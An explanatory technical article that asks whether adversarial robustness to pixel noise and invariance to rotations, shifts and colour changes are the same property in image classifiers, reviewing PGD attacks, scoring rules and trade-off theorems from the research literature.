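# Adversarial robustness and transformation invariance in image classifiers: are they the same property?

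## What the two properties are and how they are scored

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck", "cat" or "7". The best ones are neural networks, which learn from thousands or millions of labelled examples and are usually right on new pictures of the same kind. They also fail in ways that people do not. A faint pattern of noise, computed for one picture, can turn a right answer into a wrong one even though nobody would notice the noise. Tilting the picture a little or sliding it a few pixels to one side can have the same effect.

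Researchers treat resistance to these failures as two properties. A classifier is adversarially robust if no small change to the pixels can alter its answer. It is transformation-invariant if its answer stays the same under natural changes such as a rotation, a shift, a change of contrast or a new texture. Both properties require the answer to stay the same when the picture changes in a way people would ignore, so a classifier that had really learned the shape of a 7 might be expected to have both. Determining whether they are one property takes proofs and experiments, and most of the directly relevant experiments date from 2018 to 2021. The answer depends largely on the scoring, because researchers use "robustness" and "invariance" to name several different quantities.

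### Images as lists of numbers

A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), with one value per pixel in a grey image and three in a colour image. Here, x is the list, y is the correct label and f(x) is the classifier's answer.

Three small image datasets come up often. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MNIST* gives the split as 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with about 1,000 test images per digit. Fashion-MNIST has the same size and format but shows ten kinds of clothing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, Pr[f(x) = y].

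### Robustness to pixel noise

The usual measure of a perturbation's size is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ε-ball around x is the set of all images x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so every pixel value may change by up to ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. The norm is only a stand-in for what people can see, as Modas (2022) points out in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, and perceptibility itself is subjective.

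Robust accuracy is the share of test images that stay correct across the whole ball:

Pr[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

An image counts as robustly classified only if the classifier is right on every image in the ball around it. Nobody can check them all, and Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) note in *Can we have it all?* that measuring this kind of robustness exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Researchers instead attack the classifier and count the images it still classifies correctly.

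The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It relies on the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a network with parameters θ does badly on image x with label y. Ordinary training adjusts θ to bring the loss down. PGD leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

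xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Kamath and colleagues start from a random point and take 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, or 10 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

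An attack can fail to find adversarial examples that exist, so the robust accuracy a paper reports is an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD might be missing by restarting it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, but acknowledged that an isolated point with much higher loss could still exist.

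Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, and 46% on CIFAR-10, against the strongest attacks they tried.

### Invariance to transformations

Let T be a transformation, such as a rotation by 10°. A classifier f is invariant to T if

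f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier, which should assign the same label to a photograph and its mirror image. For a classifier f and a transformation T, this means f(Tx) = f(x). Adding a fixed noise pattern δ is also a transformation, Tx = x + δ, so a label that stays constant throughout the ε-ball around x satisfies the same equation for a different set of transformations. This is the best reason to suspect that the two properties are the same.

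Invariance is related to equivariance, in which the output changes predictably with the input: f(Tx) = T′f(x). Kvinge and colleagues give the example of a program that draws boxes around objects. When the image rotates, the boxes should rotate too. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) uses the term "same-equivariance" for the case in which T′ is the same operation as T.

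The distinction matters because people often describe a network as rotation-invariant when its design only makes its inner layers equivariant. Most image classifiers rely on convolution, which slides a small filter across the image. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) shows that shifting the input shifts the filter's responses by the same amount, but rotating the input does not simply rotate them. Adding rotated copies of each filter makes the full stack of responses equivariant to rotation. To produce an invariant label, the network must then discard the orientation, typically by pooling, which merges many responses into one. According to Kamath and colleagues, even these networks need augmentation in practice, meaning transformed copies of the training images, before their labels hold steady under random rotation.

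*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) defines a third notion that is closer to robustness. It calls a function group-Lipschitz if it is stable under small transformations. A classifier could be stable in this way under a 3° tilt and still fail under a 90° rotation.

Exact invariance is rare, so researchers score how near a network comes. Three scores are in use. With r for a transformation drawn at random from an allowed range, they are:

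- rate of invariance: Pr[ f(r(x)) = f(x) ]
- random-transformation accuracy: Pr[ f(r(x)) = y ]
- worst-transformation accuracy: Pr[ f(Tx) = y for every T in the range ]

For the last of these, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran a grid search over rotations up to 30° and, on the small images, shifts up to 3 pixels. They tried 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 versions of each image. A grid search is feasible because a rotation with a shift has only three adjustable numbers, while pixel noise on an MNIST digit has 784. It is also necessary, because gradient attacks that work well on pixel noise can make a network look much safer from rotation than it is. A gradient attack on the angle and the shift left an ordinary MNIST network with 80% accuracy, while the grid search reduced it to 26%.

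### Worst case and average case

Comparisons between the two properties often vary both the set of allowed changes (pixel noise or transformations) and whether the score counts the worst change in the set or a typical one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes the two scoring rules. Its benchmark averages accuracy over blur, fog, snow and similar damage, rather than measuring the worst case over small noise tailored to the classifier.

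*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the difference between average-case and worst-case robustness geometrically, using the error set, which is all the images that a classifier gets wrong. Average-case robustness is the chance that a randomly altered image falls outside that set. Worst-case robustness is the chance that a test image lies more than ε away from it. Suppose that one in a thousand images in the ball of radius ε around every test image belongs to the error set. Random noise from the ball would then cause errors on 0.1% of test images, while a perfect attack would cause errors on all of them.

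Accuracy under rotation also depends on the scoring rule. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network had 99.31% clean accuracy, 94.23% when each image got one random rotation and shift, and 26.02% when each image got the worst one. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 92.62%, 60.93% and 2.80% on the same three measures. For each dataset, the network and the range of transformations were the same throughout.

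Some or all of the gap between a network's accuracy under PGD and its accuracy under random rotation may come from comparing a worst case with an average, so the gap alone does not show that noise and rotation test different things. Kamath and colleagues chose this comparison because random rotations are closer to what people use in training.

### Keeping a label and getting it right

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) calls a classifier robust at x if its answer is the same throughout the ball around x, and astute if that answer is also correct. Robust accuracy, despite its name, measures astuteness, whereas the rate of invariance measures only whether the answer stays the same.

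A program that answers "3" to everything scores 100% on constancy under both noise and rotation, even in the worst case, but is right only about 10% of the time on MNIST. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that only a constant classifier can keep its label within some fixed distance of every possible input, since any other classifier has borders between labels and some inputs lie right beside them. The paper instead measures the share of examples on which a classifier is both accurate and robust.

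Real networks can approach this extreme. Kvinge and colleagues measured how much the output probabilities of several networks changed under rotation, using a range of image datasets. Untrained networks with random weights were more invariant than trained ones, including those with rotation equivariance built in. The researchers suspect this is because untrained networks barely respond to their input.

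The distinction matters less for accurate networks. If clean accuracy and the rate of invariance are both 99%, the network is right before and after the transformation on at least 98% of images, because each kind of failure affects only 1% of them. If clean accuracy is 55%, the same rate of invariance includes many images that the network gets wrong both times. Adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the distinction matters there. Kamath and colleagues plot constancy in their main figures and report similar trends when they plot accuracy.

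### When invariance is the wrong goal

A 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9. A classifier that is invariant to that rotation must give both images the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, sort digits by what a half-turn does to them. Invariance is correct for a 0, because the result is still a 0, and incorrect for a 6, because it becomes a 9. For a 4 they call it extrinsic, because an upside-down 4 does not occur in the data, so invariance can help or harm learning but contradicts no label. They also prove a lower bound on an invariant classifier's error. Such a classifier must give an image and all its transformed versions the same label, so at best it picks the label that most of them carry and misclassifies the rest. With printed digits, 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the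 images and the classifier must get half of those wrong, so its error is at least 10%.

They then trained a network with built-in invariance to quarter-turns and mirror flips. Its accuracy on printed 6s was 63.08%, compared with 94.93% for an ordinary network, and its accuracy on 9s was 76.17%, compared with 96.13%. This is a little better than would be possible if an upside-down 9 were identical to a 6, probably because the two differ in some fonts. On MNIST, where the handwritten 6s and 9s are more distinct, accuracy on 6s was only about four points lower. The largest drop there was on 2s, from 98.62% to 91.84%, since a flipped 2 resembles a 5.

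The range of transformations can be learned from the data. In *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (2018), a model learned a degree of rotation invariance while classifying MNIST digits as odd or even. It learned an angle of roughly 90° when the images were rotated by up to 90°, but less than 180° when they were rotated by up to 180°. The paper notes that very large angles make 6s and 9s ambiguous. More commonly, researchers fix a modest range in advance. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) requires invariance only over small sets of transformations that would not change the label a person gives an image.

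The scores depend on whether a change to an image preserves its true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes two definitions of a successful attack: the classifier's answer on the changed image differs from the true label of the original, or from the true label of the changed image. The two definitions agree when the change preserves the true label. If the change turns a 6 into a 9, a classifier that correctly answers 9 fails under the first definition but passes under the second. Robust accuracy and the transformation accuracies use the first definition, so they are fair only over ranges where the true label stays the same. Pixel noise has the same limit, because a large enough ε also allows changes to what an image shows. A classifier that keeps its answer after such a change has excessive invariance.

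### The four combinations

A classifier can score high or low on each property, which gives four combinations. Kamath and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which all used one network design, include an example of each combination. "Noise" is accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255, and "rotation" is accuracy after a random rotation of up to 180° in either direction.

| | Low on rotation | Higher on rotation |
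|---|---|---|
| **Low on noise** | Ordinary training: noise 0.05%, rotation 33.99%, clean 92.89% | Training on rotated images: noise 0.00%, rotation 83.78%, clean 85.00% |
| **Higher on noise** | Adversarial training: noise 44.88%, rotation 33.07%, clean 80.08% | Adversarial training on rotated images: noise 32.79%, rotation 53.69%, clean 54.60% |

If the two properties were the same, the top-right and bottom-left cells would be empty, because every classifier that was accurate on clean images would score high on both properties or low on both. This assumes that both properties are scored on the worst allowed change to each image, and that no allowed change alters the true label.

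The evidence for the bottom-left cell seems strong. Adversarial training raised accuracy under noise from almost nothing to 45% but did not raise accuracy under rotation. Worst-case scoring would not move the network out of that cell, because accuracy under the worst rotation can never exceed accuracy under a random one. The evidence for the top-right cell is weaker, since 83.78% is an average and the same network might do much worse against the worst angle for each image.

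Even so, a single classifier in either cell shows only that the two properties are not identical. They could still be linked if a rotation small enough to fit inside the ε-ball is covered by the same guarantee as the noise, or if training for one property regularly raises or lowers the other. Testing for the second kind of link requires networks with similar clean accuracy. The network in the bottom-right cell classifies only 54.60% of unaltered images correctly, and because the ε-ball includes the unaltered image, its score under noise cannot be higher than that.

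## Mathematical results on whether one property implies the other

A classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ε-ball around an image also gives that answer for every rotated, shifted or faded copy in the ball. Robustness therefore implies invariance to some transformations, and simple arithmetic shows which ones. Invariance does not imply robustness. In a few theorems the two properties conflict, but these results rely on linear classifiers, local approximations or artificial data, and one of them rules out much less than it appears to.

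### Transformations that fit inside the ε-ball

Robustness at an image x guarantees that the classifier gives Tx the same label as x if ‖Tx − x‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that the transformation T changes no pixel value by more than ε. For example, scaling the contrast about mid-grey by a factor c turns a pixel value v into 0.5 + c(v − 0.5). For c below 1, this changes the value by (1 − c)|v − 0.5|. No value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey, so none changes by more than 0.5(1 − c).

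*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses ε = 0.3, a common limit for MNIST. Setting 0.5(1 − c) ≤ 0.3 gives c ≥ 0.4. At c = 0.4, black becomes 0.3 and white becomes 0.7, so the digit has lost 60% of its contrast but is still inside the ball. Shifting the original digit sideways by one pixel moves white pixels to where black ones were along a sharp stroke. Those values change by nearly 1, more than three times the limit. Robustness within this limit therefore covers the fading but not the shift, even though a person would notice the fading at once and might well miss the shift.

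For CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the covered range is roughly a tenth as large. Contrast can fall only to c = 0.94. A one-pixel shift stays in the ball only if no two neighbouring pixels in the direction of the shift differ by more than eight brightness steps, which rules out almost every photograph.

Shifts smaller than a pixel need interpolation, which makes each new pixel value a weighted average of neighbouring old values. A shift by a fraction s of a pixel changes a value by s times the difference between neighbours, so on a full black-to-white edge s can be at most ε to keep the change within ε. A small rotation by θ radians moves a point r pixels from the centre by about rθ pixels, which also limits the angle.

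| Change to the image | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the contrast by a factor c | down to c = 0.4 | down to c = 0.94 |
| Raise the contrast by a factor c, cutting values off at 0 and 1 | up to c = 2.5 | up to c = 1.06 |
| Add the same amount to every pixel | up to 0.3 | up to 0.031 |
| Shift an image that has a black-to-white edge | up to 0.3 pixels | up to 0.03 pixels |
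| Rotate an image that has such an edge 10 pixels from the centre | up to about 1.7° | up to about 0.2° |

Within these ranges, a classifier's worst-transformation accuracy cannot be lower than its true robust accuracy, because a classifier that is right on every image in the ball is also right on every transformed copy in it. A PGD attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so its result does not certify anything about accuracy under contrast changes.

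Rotations of 30° and shifts of 3 pixels, the ranges that Engstrom and colleagues searched, are far outside the ball on both datasets. Many colour changes are too. Xie, He and Fang (2026) note in *TaFD* that colour transformations move an image a large distance in the usual pixel norms but leave it looking realistic.

Adversarial robustness does not imply invariance to shifts. Jacobsen and colleagues describe an MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white, with the threshold at 0.5, before passing the image to a neural network. If a digit contains only pure black and pure white, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 never moves it across the threshold, so the network receives the same input with or without the attack. The classifier is therefore perfectly robust to attacks of this size on such digits, even if the network changes its answer with every one-pixel shift.

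### What exact invariance implies about pixel noise

The converse would be that a classifier with perfect invariance must resist pixel noise. Kamath and colleagues work out what does follow. Suppose that f is exactly invariant to a transformation T that only rearranges pixels, such as a quarter-turn, a mirror flip or a circular shift (in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other). Suppose also that an attacker has found a perturbation A(x) that changes the answer on x. Transform the perturbation too, and add it to the transformed image:

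f(Tx + T A(x)) = f(T(x + A(x))) = f(x + A(x)) ≠ f(x) = f(Tx)

The transformed perturbation therefore fools the classifier on the transformed image. It is the same size as the original perturbation, because rearranging the pixel changes does not alter the largest change. The same argument works in reverse, so the fooling rate (the share of images whose classification the best attack can change) is the same on the original and the transformed data.

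This equality between two fooling rates does not limit what their value can be. A classifier that always answers "3" is exactly invariant and has a fooling rate of 0%. A classifier that adds up the brightness values of all the pixels and answers "even" or "odd" is also exactly invariant to quarter-turns, flips and circular shifts, because rearranging the pixels never changes the sum. Yet changing one pixel by a single step out of 255 flips its answer on every image, which is a fooling rate of 100%.

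Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, argue that equivariant layers do improve robustness. Their theory uses the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score. Dividing the margin by the steepest rate at which it can change near the image gives a safe radius, within which the rival cannot score higher. Their first theorem states that, in an equivariant network, the margin's gradient has the same length at an image and at all its rotated copies, provided that the rotation preserves lengths. They take this as support for stronger robustness guarantees, but it is the same kind of equality as in the earlier results, so an image with a tiny safe radius has rotated copies with equally tiny ones.

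Their second theorem splits a perturbation into a part along the transformation (for rotation, the direction in which the image would start to move if turned slightly) and a part at right angles to it. According to the theorem, the network's gradient varies much less along the first part than along the second. For an exactly invariant classifier, this is because its scores do not change at all along the first part. But rotation and shift together account for only three directions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker has at least 3,069 other directions to use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these networks remain susceptible to perturbations in those directions. Their rotation layers also handle only quarter-turns. An image has four versions under quarter-turns, with no gradual path between them, so for these layers the first part of the perturbation is always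 zero. The paper reports better accuracy under attack for several such networks, but these theorems do not explain the gain.

### The price of invariance in a linear classifier

Linear classifiers are simple enough to show where the two properties can coincide. A linear classifier multiplies the image by a matrix A to get one score per class. Adding noise δ to the image changes the scores by Aδ. The length of this change is at most the length of δ times the largest singular value of A, which is the greatest factor by which A can stretch any input. If this value is small, noise has little effect on the scores.

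Jacobsen and colleagues point out that invariance depends on the smallest singular value of A, which is the least factor by which A stretches an input, and on the null space of A, which is the set of directions that A maps to zero. If a change in what the picture shows lies along one of those directions, the classifier does not detect it. In a general matrix, neither the largest nor the smallest singular value determines the other. For example, a matrix that multiplies one feature by a and another by b removes the second feature when b = 0, whether a is 0.01 or 100.

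The same reasoning covers rotations and shifts. The scores stay constant under T if A(Tx − x) = 0 for every x, meaning that every difference Tx − x lies in the null space of A. With 784 pixels and ten classes, the null space has at least 774 dimensions, and requiring it to contain particular directions does not limit how strongly A responds to other directions.

A second example from Jacobsen and colleagues shows oversensitivity and excessive invariance in one classifier that is nearly perfect on ordinary test data. The task is to tell which of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point with 500 coordinates lies on. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but leaves out ten of the coordinates. An attacker can move some of an outer point's length into the omitted coordinates, which keeps it on the outer sphere but makes the classifier put it on the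 inner one. The attacker can also add length to an inner point in the omitted coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier's answer does not change. For a typical inner point, this takes a move of about 0.7. The oversensitivity appears only on outer points and the excessive invariance only on inner ones, so a test for one can miss the other entirely.

None of this requires the classifier to separate two particular classes. When it must, invariance can reduce robustness. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) calculates this reduction for two-class linear classifiers that put every circular shift of a training image in the same class as the original. Such a classifier computes w·x, the sum of the pixels x weighted by w, and compares it with a threshold. The margin here is the width of the gap between the two classes, measured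 as Euclidean (ℓ2) distance perpendicular to the boundary.

The proof rests on an average. Over all the shifts of an image, each pixel value meets each weight equally often, so the average of w·x depends only on the total brightness of the image and the total of the weights. The lowest score among the shifts of a bright image is no higher than that image's average, and the highest score among the shifts of a dark image is no lower than its own. The gap between the classes therefore cannot exceed the gap between the averages. That gap is largest when all the weights are equal, in which case w·x is itself just a measure of overall brightness. The margin of the best shift-invariant linear classifier is

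( total brightness of the dimmest image in the brighter class − total brightness of the brightest image in the darker class ) / √d

where d is the number of pixels. Shape and position have dropped out completely, and if the brightness ranges of the two classes overlap, no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate them.

Singla and colleagues use two images to show how much shift invariance can shrink a linear classifier's margin. Both images are grey (0) everywhere except for one dot, which is white (+1) in the first and black (−1) in the second. An unrestricted linear classifier can use the dot alone, which gives a margin of 2. The shift-invariant classifier uses the pixel totals, which are +1 and −1, so its margin is 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For a 28 by 28 image, d = 784 and the margin is 1/14. An attacker has to cross half the margin, so the Euclidean distance to a wrong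 answer falls from 1 to 1/28. The fall is steeper in the ℓ∞ norm. Darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by 1/784 brings the total to zero, whereas the unrestricted classifier's answer doesn't change until the dot itself has changed by 1.

A non-linear rule shows how much of this loss is due to shift invariance and how much to the linear boundary. The rule finds the pixel furthest from grey and reports whether it is lighter or darker than grey, so it is also exactly shift-invariant. To fool it on the white-dot image, an attacker has to fade the dot to 0.5 and darken some other pixel to −0.5, a Euclidean distance of about 0.71 however large the image is. Shift invariance by itself therefore reduces the distance from 1 to 0.71, and the rest of the fall to 1/28 comes from also requiring a linear boundary.

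Neural networks are not linear, but the paper's second theorem suggests that the first is still relevant to them. The second theorem uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of networks with infinitely wide layers, and covers two training images that are exact negatives of each other, as the two dot images are. An infinitely wide two-layer network without convolution learns the boundary with the wide margin. The shift-invariant convolutional version learns to compare total brightness, even though better boundaries exist. In the paper's tests, ordinary finite networks behaved similarly, and the distance to an adversarial example shrank roughly as 1/√d.

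The ranking reverses on other artificial data. Singla and colleagues trained both kinds of network on signals of 2,000 values. When each class consisted of 50 random signals at right angles to one another, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.113 for the fully connected network (one without convolution) and 0.033 for the shift-invariant one. When the classes consisted of sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other, the distances were 0.129 and 0.272. Every wave sums to zero, so by the first theorem a shift-invariant linear classifier could not have separated these classes, but the shift-invariant network did separate them and was more robust than the fully connected one.

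The difference arises because shifting a wave only produces another mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, which the class already contains, but the shifts of a single random signal can spread across all 2,000 dimensions and come close to the other class. In a further test, which used only fully connected networks, the researchers widened the gap between the classes by adding a shared component of adjustable strength to all the signals in a class. Robustness rose with the gap and, once the gap was wide, hardly depended on how many dimensions the data filled. So shift invariance seems to reduce robustness when adding the shifted copies brings the classes closer together, though the researchers call this answer tentative.

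Xie and colleagues show that invariance to colour changes can similarly reduce robustness, without assuming a linear classifier. Their analysis covers only very small changes to an image. Suppose the network's task requires its loss to respond by at least C to a change in the image along a useful direction u. The gradient of the loss must then have length at least C/‖u‖. If small colour changes must also leave the loss unchanged, the gradient has to be at right angles to all the colour directions, and its length must be at least C divided by the distance from u to the nearest combination of colour directions. With a longer gradient, noise of a given size can raise the loss further.

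In Euclidean terms, the amount by which invariance lengthens the minimum gradient depends on the angle between the useful direction and the colour directions. The increase is zero at 90° and 1.5% at 80°, and at 30° the length doubles. The dot images are an extreme case of the same geometry. Shift invariance leaves only one direction out of 784, overall brightness, and lengthens the minimum gradient by a factor of 28. The theorem assumes that the angle is neither 0° nor 90° but does not determine it for real images, so the increase could be anywhere from negligible to severe. The theorem also compares minimum gradients, while a trained network's gradient may be far from the minimum, and it covers only the ℓp norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity, which excludes ℓ∞.

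### Data on which no classifier can resist both attacks

The results so far put a price on combining the properties. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove an actual impossibility, on a dataset adapted from one that Tsipras and colleagues had devised. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and d + 1 features that play the role of pixels:

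- one strong feature x₀, with average value y and a standard deviation of 0.5
- d weak features x₁, …, x_d, each with average value 2y/√d and a standard deviation of 1

These are the settings of the numerical example, and the theorem also covers others. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the sum of the weak features identifies it about 98% of the time, as does the strong feature alone.

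Pixel noise of size 4/√d can move the average of each weak feature from 2y/√d to −2y/√d, so that together the weak features indicate the opposite label. For large d this noise is tiny and hardly affects x₀. A classifier should therefore rely on x₀ to be robust to this noise.

The spatial attack does the reverse, hiding x₀ while leaving the weak features effectively unchanged. Tramèr and Boneh model a small rotation or shift as a rearrangement that can send x₀ to any of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Rearranging the weak features makes no difference because they are all alike, but x₀ becomes hard to find among them. Its typical value is 1, and with d = 200 about nine of the 48 weak features around it will exceed 1 by chance. The attacker can also choose the rearrangement so that the value at x₀'s original position looks like a strong feature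 for the wrong label.

Suppose one attacked example has label +1, and noise has flipped its weak features, so its strong feature indicates + and its weak features indicate −. Another has label −1, but the spatial attack has given it a false strong feature, so its features show the same pattern. The two examples look almost the same, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. The theorem states that any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), which approaches the error rate of random guessing as the range of movement grows.

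When d is at least 200 and N = 49, the classifier that reads only x₀ has an error of at most 8% under noise. Another classifier, which ignores the 49 positions and adds up the remaining weak features, has an error of at most 5% under the spatial attack. But any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5% when averaged over noise and the spatial attack.

This proves that robustness to noise does not in general imply robustness to shifts, and that for some data the two exclude each other. It does not show that images are such data. The strong feature here is a single pixel that is informative only while it stays in place, but in a photograph the evidence for "cat" is mostly a pattern spread over many pixels, and the pattern is still there after a shift. Tramèr and Boneh describe such distributions as much simpler than real data, and say that they need not be evidence that adversarial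 examples are inevitable in practice.

The same conflict arises between two kinds of pixel noise. In the version of the data where x₀ is exactly +1 or −1, the same paper proves that no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ noise, which limits the largest change to any pixel, and ℓ1 noise, which limits the sum of all the changes. An ℓ1 attacker can use the entire allowed change to flip x₀, and the average error is again at least one half. If this kind of theorem proved that robustness and invariance were different properties, it would also prove that robustness to pixel noise was at least two different properties.

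Spatial attacks do behave differently from ℓp noise when an attacker may split a budget between two types of change, for instance by using half the permitted amount of each. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, against a linear classifier, mixing two types of ℓp noise gains nothing over picking the better one for each image. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with a shift, however, is strictly stronger than either, at least for linear classifiers on this data that give every feature a positive weight and x₀ the largest.

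### A trade-off theorem that leaves room for both

Kamath and colleagues prove a related theorem about random rather than worst-case shifts, and conclude from it that adversarial and spatial robustness cannot both be high. Their data are similar. The label y is +1 or −1, and a strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The weak features have means 2cₜy/√d, where each cₜ is +1 or −1 and the signs form a fixed pattern. A transformation shifts the weak features cyclically, as a quarter-turn moves the pixels of an image around its centre, and leaves x₀, the centre pixel, in place.

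The sign pattern comes from an error-correcting code chosen so that the pattern and its shifted versions differ in at least three-eighths of their places, which makes shifts affect accuracy. When p is close to 1/2, the best classifier for the original data is at least 97% accurate on that data but at most 85% accurate after a shift, so high clean accuracy does not imply high spatial accuracy.

Their "spatial accuracy" is random-transformation accuracy, and their "adversarial accuracy" is robust accuracy, here at ε = 4/√d. The theorem has two halves:

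- if the adversarial accuracy is at least 1 − η, the spatial accuracy is at most ηp/(1 − p)
- if the spatial accuracy is at least 1 − η, the adversarial accuracy is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p

The first half looks severe. With p = 0.95, an adversarial accuracy of 99% (η = 0.01) would cap the spatial accuracy at 19%.

But the classifier sign(x₀), which reads only the centre pixel, is perfectly invariant and, for d above 16, perfectly robust on the data that are supposed to show a conflict. No shift moves that pixel, so the classifier's answer never changes under a transformation and its rate of invariance is 100%. At these values of d, the noise is smaller than 1 and cannot change the sign of x₀, so the fooling rate is 0%. The classifier is right whenever x₀ equals y, so its clean, spatial and adversarial accuracy are each 95%.

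The theorem is still correct. For this classifier η = 0.05, and the first half caps the spatial accuracy at 0.05 × 0.95/0.05 = 95%, which it meets exactly. What the theorem excludes can be read off from the inequality behind it, whose proof is in the paper's *Supplementary Material*:

adversarial accuracy ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) × spatial accuracy

If both accuracies equal some value a, rearranging gives a ≤ p. So they cannot both exceed 95%, but nothing prevents both from reaching it.

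The 99% case cannot arise, because no classifier on these data can have an adversarial accuracy above p. This follows because the same inequality holds with clean accuracy in place of spatial accuracy, and adversarial accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, since the attacker can leave an image unchanged. At p = 0.95, an adversarial accuracy of 95% caps the spatial accuracy at 95%, but at an adversarial accuracy of 94.7% the cap is already 100%. The theorem therefore shows only that a classifier with perfect spatial accuracy must fall about 0.3 percentage points short of the maximum adversarial accuracy.

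The bound is stricter at lower values of p. When p = 1/2, the two accuracies cannot add up to more than 100%, so a classifier with 97% spatial accuracy can have at most 3% accuracy under attack. The conflict is still between robustness and accuracy. The strong feature now matches the label only by chance, so all the information about the label is in the weak features, which noise can reverse. The same limit applies to clean accuracy, with no transformation involved, so a classifier that is 97% accurate on unaltered data also gets at most 3% right under attack. The classifier sign(x₀) is still perfectly invariant and perfectly robust, but it is now right only half the time.

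The *Supplementary Material* draws a stronger conclusion from a refined version of the theorem, that high adversarial robustness makes spatial accuracy as bad as guessing. It considers two possible shifts, one of which leaves the data unchanged, and lets p approach 1/2 and η approach 0, so that the bounds on spatial accuracy close in on 50%. These two limits are incompatible. Adversarial accuracy is 1 − η and cannot exceed p on these data, so η must be at least 1 − p, which is about 1/2 when p is near 1/2. With the smallest η possible there, the upper bound on spatial accuracy is about 75%.

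On this distribution, robustness even guarantees spatial accuracy. A shift either leaves the average of each weak feature unchanged or moves it up or down by 4/√d, which is within the attacker's limit. Shifted data are therefore statistically indistinguishable from data under one of the permitted attacks, so a classifier's spatial accuracy can never be lower than its adversarial accuracy. The same observation appears in the supplement, but the lower bound given there leaves out the unshifted case and is weaker than necessary. This is in effect the containment argument again, because the shifts fit inside the ball, at least on average.

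### Why invariance can be free when robustness is not

Pixel robustness makes a classifier less accurate on these artificial data, but Yang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions invariance does not reduce accuracy. A shared loss of accuracy would be a reason to treat the two properties alike. Yang and colleagues divide all possible images into transformation sets, each containing the versions of one picture that differ by a small rotation or shift. They define the classifier's loss on an image as its highest loss on any member of that image's set.

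Their first theorem states that any classifier that minimises this worst-case loss gives the same output for every image in a set. Their second states that such a classifier also minimises the ordinary loss on unaltered images. Suppose that 90% of the images in a set are labelled "cat" and 10% "dog", and that an image's angle is unrelated to its label. The best prediction is then the same for every image in the set. If every version in the set can also occur in the data and the loss function meets a technical condition, any classifier with the lowest possible ordinary loss must be invariant.

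The proof requires three conditions. The sets must not overlap, so that each image belongs to exactly one. Within a set, the label must not depend on the version of the picture. The classifier must be the best possible one given unlimited data, among a class of functions that includes every invariant one, so the results do not guarantee that a network trained on 50,000 images will find this classifier.

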